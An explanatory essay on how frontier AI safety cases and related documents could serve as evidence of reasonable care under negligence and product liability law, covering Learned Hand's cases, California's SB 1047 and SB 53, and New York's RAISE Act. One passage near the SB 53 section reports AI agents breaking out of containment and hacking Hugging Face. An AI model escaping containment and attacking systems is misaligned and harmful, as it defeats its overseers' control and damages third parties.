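# Frontier AI safety cases as evidence of reasonable care in liability proposals

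## What a safety case is and how the law judges care

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues, from evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works have long written safety cases for their regulators. Since 2024, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have started to adopt the practice. Around the same time, legal scholars and legislators proposed that safety cases, or similar documents, should count when someone harmed by an AI system sues its developer, but they disagree about how much. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how engineers argue that a machine is safe and how American courts decide whether a defendant was careful.

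### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that a plant was safe by following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, since a firm could obey every rule without assessing the plant as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and applies the idea to AI. The International AI Safety Report has since drawn on its definition of a safety case.

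On their account a safety case has four components, which they fill in for an imaginary model.

- **Scope** fixes which system the argument covers and under what conditions it holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools around it, and must write a new case once that margin runs out.
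- **Objectives** state what "safe enough" means. Here the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- **Arguments** break the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, add up to it.
- **Evidence** consists of the observable facts behind the smallest claims, such as test results, expert judgments and reports from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave.

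The arguments are the most difficult part of a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument about hacking. The developer's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists the easiest routes to harm, such as the model letting a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security professional could. Nobody can test that on a real power grid, so the developer uses hacking exercises instead and gives evidence that success in the exercises corresponds to success in real attacks. A model that fails even the easy exercises presumably can't carry out harder attacks either. The template relies on monitoring after release for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. It also includes "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite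 the evidence.

This is an *inability* argument: the model is safe because it is too weak to do the damage. The argument quickly became outdated. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that models have arguably overtaken all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards hold, or that the model reliably declines to use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for supporting these arguments were not yet well established.

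Several other documents resemble a safety case. A checklist records the steps a developer took but doesn't argue that those steps are enough, so a developer can complete it while the system remains dangerous. A model card, the summary of properties and test results that developers publish with a model, contains much of the same evidence as a safety case but usually leaves readers to judge whether the results show that the model is safe. A company-wide safety framework is a plan for assessing and reducing risk across all of a developer's frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer may cite its framework in a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must show both that it followed the framework and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

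Safety cases and negligence suits also differ in who bears the burden of proof. In a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) bases a regulatory proposal on that principle. A regulator would set a limit for each type of risk, perhaps one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, and the developer would have to demonstrate that the risk stayed below that limit. In an American negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless.

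Feakins and colleagues, who write from within safety engineering, think AI safety cases leave out much of the method used in older industries. Engineers in those industries begin the case at the design stage and maintain it until they scrap the system. Most AI proposals focus on release and argue from tests on a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because its test flights succeeded. They fear "paper safety", in which the document becomes a rubber stamp. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that promotes safety cases, concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. A court that received one now would therefore be judging a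 developer's best attempt, with known gaps.

### Negligence and the measure of care

Tort law allows injured people to sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence. FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists duty, breach, causation and damages as the four elements of a negligence claim.

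A plaintiff can usually establish a duty of care when an AI system causes physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. Breach means falling short of that care. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the breach led to the injury, which can be hard because a fraud victim, for example, may never learn that an AI system was involved. If a criminal misused the system, the developer may also escape liability on the ground that the misuse was unforeseeable. Damages require a loss that the law recognizes, and Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

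A safety case bears mainly on breach, since it records what the developer did and why it thought that sufficient. It also bears on foreseeability, where it can weaken the developer's defense. A developer that has written twenty pages on how criminals might use its model will struggle to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable. Knowledge of risk has already mattered in an early AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son became attached to a role-playing chatbot and killed himself. The policy organization Fathom reports that the judge let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's developers knew of its risks.

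What counts as reasonable care? The best-known formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge with a cargo of flour broke from its moorings in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours, so nobody noticed the leak. Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving it unattended? Hand wrote that liability depends on whether

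$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of adequate precautions, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the gravity of the injury if it happens. A defendant who skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent is negligent. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that barges were constantly on the move in a crowded wartime harbor, that an accident was therefore likely enough, and that keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a fair thing to ask.

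The formula shows how a typical safety case differs from the question a court has to answer. In a typical safety case, the developer argues that the risk, $P$ and $L$ taken together, stays below a threshold. Hand's test instead compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A developer can therefore be negligent in running a small risk if a precaution with little burden would have removed it. Running a large risk may not be negligent if every precaution, including holding the system back, would have imposed a burden greater than the expected harm it prevented. If a safety case omits the precautions the developer considered and rejected, it omits $B$. Some older industries come closer to Hand's test because they recognize a middle band of risk, described by Buhl and colleagues, within which an operator must take every reasonable measure. A safety case for an AI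 system in that band would have to address the burden of further safeguards.

Courts also consider custom, meaning what others in the trade usually do, but they treat it as evidence that is not conclusive. The standard authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast, passed a harbor of refuge in fair weather, and each then lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had picked up a forecast and taken shelter. These two had only their masters' private radio sets, neither of which worked. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what most of its competitors did, but it still lost the case. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Hand wrote, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a device that is cheap and available.

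A frontier developer therefore cannot excuse the lack of a safety case by showing that its competitors do not write them either. Writing the same kind of safety case as everyone else does not prove that it took care. Hand also gave weight to the fact that some owners had fitted radios, and called the others "too slack". Similarly, if one developer's safety case describes a safeguard, a plaintiff could cite that safeguard as evidence that another developer was careless to go without it.

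Custom may count for even less in AI than it did in the tugboat case. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, which they disclose drafting with ChatGPT's help, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) argue that an industry's customs deserve weight because they reflect accumulated experience, and a new industry has little of it. Still, Hand did not reject custom entirely. In the barge case, he left open whether custom should determine if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

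Violating a safety statute can by itself establish breach if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that sort of harm. Lawyers call this negligence *per se*, and an example is driving at night without the headlights that a statute requires. Courts normally treat legal requirements as a minimum, because a careful person sometimes has to do more than the legislature thought to require. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that compliance is therefore by default "simply evidence of reasonable care, not a safe harbor from liability". Congress can change this by displacing state tort law, as it has for some claims over approved medical devices, but Hurwitz and Lu find that courts are reluctant to infer that it has done so unless it says so clearly. A developer that files a safety case because a regulator requires one thus gains evidence for its defense but not,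 without more, protection from liability.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Negligence liability depends on conduct, so a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its system is as harmful as a careless developer's. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It is also the kind to which a safety case is most directly relevant, because a safety case largely records precautions and the reasoning behind them.

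Product liability holds commercial sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues more accurately describe it as a mixture of rules, some of which closely resemble negligence. These rules vary by state. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, so it is unsettled whether product liability covers AI systems at all. Even if it does, it would miss some harms, because a developer can injure people without selling anything, for example by using a dangerous model internally or letting thieves copy it.

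Strict liability, in its purest form, makes a defendant pay however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of flying rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger. Courts reserve the rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and they rarely add to the list. Where the rule applies, even a flawless safety case is no defense, and it might help the plaintiff. In deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how far reasonable care can reduce its risks, and a developer that candidly describes the danger remaining after all its safeguards gives them evidence of this.

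### How much weight a document can carry

Suppose a developer writes a safety case which concludes that its model cannot help anyone build a computer worm. The developer releases the model, someone uses it to build a worm, and the owners of the ruined machines sue the developer for negligence. How much the safety case helps the developer depends on the rule the court applies to it.

Under the weakest rule, the document is *admissible evidence*. The judge lets the jury see it, experts for each side critique it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The owners can use it too, perhaps to show that the developer's own staff had listed the danger and then tested for it badly. Courts already treat technical standards this way. In the decisions that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, the parties often argued more about whether a standard would help or mislead the jury than about whether it defined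 reasonable care.

Under a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, the court accepts that the developer was careful unless the owners bring evidence to the contrary, such as proof that the testers used a weaker version of the model than the one on sale. The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption of this type. Regulators presume that developers who follow recognized standards comply with the Act, but compliance is not the same as freedom from liability. Presumptions can also work against developers. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from that fact alone, and also considers a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

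An *affirmative defense* requires the developer to prove that it met certain conditions, such as writing the safety case in the required form and getting an independent auditor to approve it. If it does, it wins, even if the owners can show that a careful developer would have done more. A legislature could also make the defense partial, so that it reduces what the developer owes or rules out punitive damages but leaves the rest of the claim in place.

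*Immunity* is stronger still, because it can end the suit early, before discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. The best-known American example is Section 230, a 1996 federal provision under which online platforms generally cannot be sued over what their users post, whether or not they took care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think so broad a shield would be a mistake for frontier AI. They consider conditional immunity, which a developer would earn by meeting set standards, an open question that needs much more study. A safe harbor is a defense or immunity that protects a defendant who has met stated conditions.

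Each step up shifts more of the decision from the jury to the people who write the conditions and check that the developer has met them. A jury can disbelieve a poor safety case when it is only evidence, but under a conditional immunity, an auditor's approval of the same document may determine the outcome of a lawsuit before anyone is harmed.

Few of the liability proposals of 2023 and 2024 use the term "safety case". Buhl and colleagues do, but they mention liability only in passing, suggesting that a regulator could consult a safety case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent. Most of the other proposals refer to related documents, such as safety protocols, test results, audits and certificates. A certificate that a developer followed a procedure differs from a safety case because it contains no argument that the procedure made the system safe.

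The proposals take four broad positions. Some legislators and scholars would have courts weigh safety documents as evidence of reasonable care, as California's SB 1047 would have written into law. Those who favor product liability would have courts judge the system itself, with the developer's records as evidence of its defects and of possible safer designs. Supporters of safe harbors would protect developers from some or all claims if they met documented safety conditions. Advocates of strict liability, including Weil, would make developers pay for certain harms however good their documents were.

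## Safety documents as evidence for a court to weigh

American courts can already consider a developer's safety documents when judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The proposals in this group would require developers to write these documents or would set rules for how courts interpret them, but a good document alone would not be enough for a developer to win the case.

### Credit for investigating risks

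Van der Merwe and colleagues made a brief proposal of this kind in May 2024. They worry that negligence law may push companies to reduce their exposure to lawsuits rather than the danger itself, for example by not looking too closely at what a model can do. They suggest a legislature could respond by requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or by specifying that doing so is evidence that a developer was not negligent.

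A legislature could adopt both measures. Under a duty to document, a developer that keeps no records violates a statute, and a plaintiff can point to the violation. The evidence rule gives developers some credit in court for the records they keep.

A developer can investigate a risk and still fail to address it. In one scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it, and someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose instead that the company had checked, found that the model could write such a worm, and released it anyway behind a flimsy filter. Under the evidence rule, the testing would count in the company's favor, but the results would count heavily against it. The proposal doesn't explain how a court should weigh the two together. A statute would probably have to,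 because otherwise developers would claim credit for carefully recording dangers they then ignored.

Courts should weigh a safety document as evidence rather than let it settle whether the developer took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a regulator has to update its requirements before harm occurs, in a fast-moving field where companies know more than it does. A court can decide after the fact what care required in a particular case. They also describe a bias that should make courts wary of a developer's own assessment. If each company acts on its own estimate of the risk, the companies that release models most eagerly will be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally", so the most reassuring document may come from the developer with the worst judgment.

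Writing about regulation in October 2024, Buhl and colleagues suggested that a regulator could combine safety cases with liability, and use them "to retrospectively assess if a developer was negligent" in releasing a model. A regulator can write specific rules for managing risk, such as a list of required tests, or it can let developers choose their methods and use safety cases to check whether they have done enough. Combining safety cases with liability would be an alternative to the approach in nuclear power and rail, where operators need approval of the safety case before they get a license.

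A safety case would suit use as evidence in court partly because the developer writes it before the harm, so it records what the developer believed at the time and on what grounds. Its stated scope would also help. If the case allowed for one year of improvement in the tools around the model, and the accident happened in month fifteen, a reviewer could ask why nobody had written a new case.

Buhl and colleagues concede that specific rules give developers more legal certainty than safety cases do, and that reviewers, who must use their own judgment, will sometimes pass an inadequate safety case. If a safety case is reviewed only after an accident, the developer learns too late whether it was good enough.

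### The documents that SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the fullest attempt to put this approach into a statute. The version both houses passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost above 100 million dollars. It addressed "critical harms", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

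Developers had to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of such harms. Before training began, a developer needed a written safety and security protocol setting out protections that would satisfy that duty if the developer carried them out. In effect, each developer had to write down its own standard of care in advance, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information, and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request.

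Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year and list any failures. The developer had to keep the protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. The extra five years matter because a lawsuit may start well after the developer withdraws the model.

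Finally, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of release and then annually. Of all these documents, the statement came closest to a safety case. The protocol described methods, but in the statement the officer had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent them even if everyone complied with it. The officer also had to describe how they had verified all this, including which materials they had read.

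### The four factors, applied to a power cut

Section 22606(b) of the bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models;
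4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed its model's risks of critical harm.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Marlow releases a model that the bill covers. Nine months later, a criminal gang connects the model to a set of ordinary hacking tools, making it far more capable than the model alone. The gang uses its step-by-step instructions to shut down a regional power grid, causing $700 million in damage. An ordinary person could not have found those instructions elsewhere; if they could, the bill would not count this as a critical harm. The Attorney General sues Marlow.

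*Quality of the protocol.* Marlow's protocol lists attacks on power grids as a danger, sets a maximum score on hacking exercises and explains what staff must do if the model exceeds it. But the exercises test the model without tools. The bill required developers to describe in detail how their tests dealt with later modifications, which it defined to include giving the model access to tools. Marlow can show that most of the protocol was thorough, but the attack used the model with tools, which the exercises had not tested.

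*Faithful implementation.* Marlow committed in its protocol to a new round of exercises every three months. It ran two rounds but skipped the third, a few weeks before the attack, because staff were busy with another release. This looks careless, but it may not have mattered, because the third round, like the first two, would have tested the model without tools and would probably have found nothing. The Attorney General could recover a penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the skipped round might add little to the claim.

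These first two factors depend on each other. If courts looked only at whether a developer had kept its promises, developers could best limit their legal risk by promising very little or by making their protocols too vague to break. The first factor corrects this by letting the court judge the promises as well.

Five other companies have comparably powerful models. Three of them test with tools attached, one doesn't, and one has redacted the relevant pages. Marlow doesn't run such tests, so its protocol is worse than most. If all five had skipped them too, Marlow could have called its protocol "comparable", but that would not have been enough to show reasonable care, just as the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could not rely on its competitors' lack of radios. The Attorney General could have asked every developer for its full protocol, and so could have compared them much better than a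 private plaintiff reading redacted copies.

*Rigor of investigation and management.* Five months before the attack, a Marlow engineer connected the model to hacking tools and found that its success rate doubled. The engineer wrote a memo. Managers estimated that testing for this and monitoring customers for it would cost 2 million dollars and would lower the chance of a major attack over the next year by one percentage point. They put it off. Marlow can claim credit for investigating and for documenting what it found. It did badly at managing the risk. If a major attack means at least 500 million dollars of damage, Hand's formula gives, in millions of dollars,

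$$B = 2 \quad < \quad P \times L = 0.01 \times 500 = 5$$

where $P$ is the reduction in probability that the precaution would have bought. On its own figures, Marlow skipped a precaution that was worth its cost.

None of the four factors mentions cost, so a court would have had to consider it under the ordinary meaning of reasonable care, which the list did not displace. The bill also did not rank or weight the factors, so two judges could have read the same file and disagreed. Marlow would probably lose on these facts, mostly because of the memo.

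With different facts, "not conclusive" would work against a careful developer. If Marlow had tested the model with tools, found little danger and monitored its customers, and the gang had used a technique that nobody had foreseen, all four factors would have favored Marlow. But the bill separately prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could still have argued that releasing this model at all posed such a risk, and a court could have agreed.

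### Who could sue, and what the bill left alone

The bill let the Attorney General sue over violations, and employees could ask a court for an order against retaliation for whistleblowing. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones 30 percent. If Marlow had spent 200 million dollars on that computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 20 million, far less than the 700 million dollars of damage. But the Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages. A developer could not use its contracts to shift liability for violations onto its customers.

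The power company, or a factory that lost a week's production, would have had to rely on ordinary tort law, with its usual limits on purely financial losses. The California Legislature left that law in place. The bill's duties added to existing ones and did not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The four factors concerned reasonable care "as required in Section 22603" of the bill, so they would not have bound a judge in a private negligence suit. Still, the plaintiff's lawyers could have shown the jury the same documents and made similar arguments.

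The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, notes that developers already face liability if they fail to take reasonable care, and that the bill only "provides more clarity". That is fair about the duty, but the record-keeping would probably have mattered more to private plaintiffs than the clarity. Tort law doesn't require a company to write a protocol or keep repeatable test records for years, as the bill would have. The bill would have exempted the state's copies of protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, but a plaintiff could still have sought the same documents from the developer in discovery.

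### From exemption to evidence

Early drafts of SB 1047 gave the developer's safety argument a much bigger role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 2024 version, under which a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, even after allowing for later modifications. The developer would certify this under penalty of perjury, with its reasons, to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties, including the safety protocol.

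This was close to a safety case built on an inability argument. A successful one exempted the developer from the statute, though not from tort law. A developer that made an honest mistake still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model, unless its original determination had been unreasonable.

The March draft also required the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, so its drafters expected private suits and wanted juries to have help. The later *Section-By-Section Summary* lists three duties for the agency eventually given oversight, and proposing jury instructions is not one of them. The four factors offered some similar guidance, but only for the bill's own duty of care.

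Amendments in the spring renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", for developers that could give "reasonable assurance" that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. Legislators later removed the exemption. By August 2024, "reasonable assurance" had become the standard for developers' precautions, and that month legislators replaced it with "reasonable care".

The last change, from assurance to care, altered what a safety document had to achieve. A developer might take every sensible precaution and still be unable to give assurance about the result, because the available tests can't support so strong a conclusion. To show care, a developer has to defend only its conduct, and its argument can have gaps as long as a reasonable developer would have done no better. Given how immature AI safety cases were in 2024, the care standard was easier to meet honestly, but it also made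 the bill weaker as a way of stopping a dangerous release. The same revisions softened the signed statement. The *Summary* notes that the final bill had dropped its only criminal penalty, which was for intentionally lying on such a document.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no court ever applied the four factors. His veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. That objection concerns which models the bill covered and does not address the merits of the factors.

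### Voluntary standards as evidence

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that, with the bill gone, plaintiffs could get a similar result from existing law. They infer from the tugboat case, in which following common practice was no excuse, that voluntary standards "already carry legal force". Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that organizations devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Leading developers have publicly warned of catastrophic risks, and in 2023 several made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that mentioned the NIST framework. Kierans and colleagues conclude that developers without a plan for halting already appear to be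 breaching their duty of care.

The modest version of this argument is sound. A plaintiff can present the NIST framework to a jury, and a developer will find it awkward to call the framework unreasonable after endorsing it.

The stronger version goes too far. No published standard required the tugboat owner to fit radios, so the case doesn't establish that a voluntary standard defines how much care is enough. NIST tells organizations to apply the framework as suits their needs and resources, and the White House commitments cited it as one example of a forum for developing shared standards, without committing companies to follow all of it. A plaintiff would also have to prove causation. If a thief copies a model from a badly secured server, the lack of a plan to halt its deployment may have had nothing to do with the injury. Kierans and colleagues soften their claim later in the paper, writing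 that such standards are "not automatically binding".

Kierans and colleagues cite 2021 work on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. On that basis, Kierans and colleagues recommend that frontier developers write a safety case for each major release and include any unexpected capabilities discovered during training. They also want a certification program that caps liability, which goes beyond treating documents as evidence.

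A standard of care is of little use to a plaintiff who can't find out what the developer did. Kierans and colleagues describe the European AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the company could try to rebut this. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

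### California's SB 53

Wiener then introduced a narrower California bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above 500 million dollars) to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of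 catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

None of these documents is a safety case. A developer has to summarize its risk assessments, which it may do in a model card, but it doesn't have to argue that the results show the model is safe enough.

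SB 53 also omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care and its list of factors for courts to weigh. Its closest equivalent is a statement of legislative intent that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up liability provisions. A California Legislature analysis lists some of the late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

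Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty under SB 53. The act gives people injured by a model no claim, although employees who work on serious risks can sue over retaliation. As with SB 1047, the act leaves other remedies intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence suit and use the published documents in that suit.

Those documents could be useful to plaintiffs. The framework has to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a plaintiff can quote the developer's own account of the standards it follows. This strengthens the argument of Kierans and colleagues. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a plaintiff can also see when it dropped a safeguard and what reason it gave.

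In a penalty suit, however, the state can punish a developer for breaking its framework but has no clear way to punish it for writing a weak one that covers the required topics. The first factor of SB 1047 addressed this problem. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law. Until it does, arguments that a framework was inadequate are more likely to arise in negligence suits.

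The reporting rules also have gaps. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The late amendments had narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, and a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047's wider definition would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident in which a model, acting without a user's request, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would arguably have qualified.

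### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's model and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years.

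The act is more explicit than SB 53 about private lawsuits. Its enforcement section, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), states that nothing in the act creates a private right of action. It also preserves a developer's ability to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, which is the argument one would expect in a case of criminal misuse. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An earlier text, Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), set the limit for a first violation at $10 million.

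Ordinary negligence claims probably survive here as well. The earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *Duties and obligations* (2026), provided, like the Californian bills, that it would not limit existing remedies, and the amended act still has a section titled "Duties and obligations". In any case, declining to create a new right to sue does not remove existing rights.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
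|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Main documents | Protocol, test records, audit report, signed statement | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risks | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risks, disclosure statement |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
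| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, and a week later its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports will start in 2027. In California, the Attorney General and a state senator have introduced a further bill, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

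## Safety records in product liability claims

Supporters of product liability want courts to judge the AI system itself, regardless of how diligent its developer was. They value the developer's *safety record* (its safety cases, protocols, test results, audits and internal messages) mainly as evidence that an injured person can use to prove a claim.

*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that people harmed by an AI system may be unable to prove that it caused the harm, or even to recognize that it did. Audits and test results can help them trace the cause and decide whether to sue. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, warned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. That tactic works less well under product liability than under negligence, because a system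 can be defective no matter how many audits its maker commissioned.

### Rejected safeguards and the design-defect tests

American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a crack in a soda bottle. If a developer's safety case describes a filter that blocks hacking requests, and a configuration error leaves the filter off for a week, the safety case helps to prove a manufacturing defect. The developer can't excuse the defect by showing that its staff were careful. Most complaints about frontier models will concern design instead, because the model that did the damage is usually the one the developer meant to release.

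Most states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, gave this *risk-utility* test its best-known form in 1998. Under that form, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff usually has to propose the alternative.

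An expert witness can build a stepladder with wider feet and show the jury that it stays upright, but no expert witness will retrain a frontier model with different safeguards to see whether an attack would have failed. An outsider may not even know which safeguards were feasible. The developer's notes on the safeguards it considered and rejected can provide that information.

Take Marlow, the hypothetical developer whose model a gang used to shut down a regional power grid. Suppose a man on a home ventilator suffers brain damage during the blackout and sues. Assume that the court treats the model as a product and the attack as foreseeable. Marlow's managers had declined to spend 2 million dollars on testing and customer monitoring that, on their own estimate, would have prevented 5 million dollars of expected harm. The man's lawyers can offer that monitoring as the alternative design. Let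 $\Delta R$ be the expected harm that the alternative prevents, $C$ its cost to the developer and $\Delta U$ the usefulness that customers lose. The design fails the test when

$$\Delta R > C + \Delta U$$

On Marlow's figures, in millions of dollars, the design fails if $5 > 2 + \Delta U$, so Marlow loses this point unless monitoring would have cost its customers at least 3 million dollars in lost usefulness. Monitoring might have done so by, perhaps, locking out security researchers who use the model to find flaws before criminals do. A developer that had measured how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work would have evidence of that cost.

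The inequality is close to Hand's formula, but a negligence jury decides whether Marlow's managers behaved reasonably, while a product liability jury decides whether the design was reasonable. An honest but mistaken estimate by the managers therefore helps Marlow less in a product liability case.

Marlow can still plausibly argue that monitoring customers is a service and not part of the model's design. It can also point out that nobody had built the proposed safeguard, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped the gang. The extra testing won't count as an alternative design by itself, because a test can prevent harm only if someone acts on the result. The man's claim would be stronger if a competitor already used the same safeguard.

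The plaintiff's best evidence, the memo and the managers' estimate, probably isn't in the safety case. Internal messages are stronger evidence for this test than the finished safety case.

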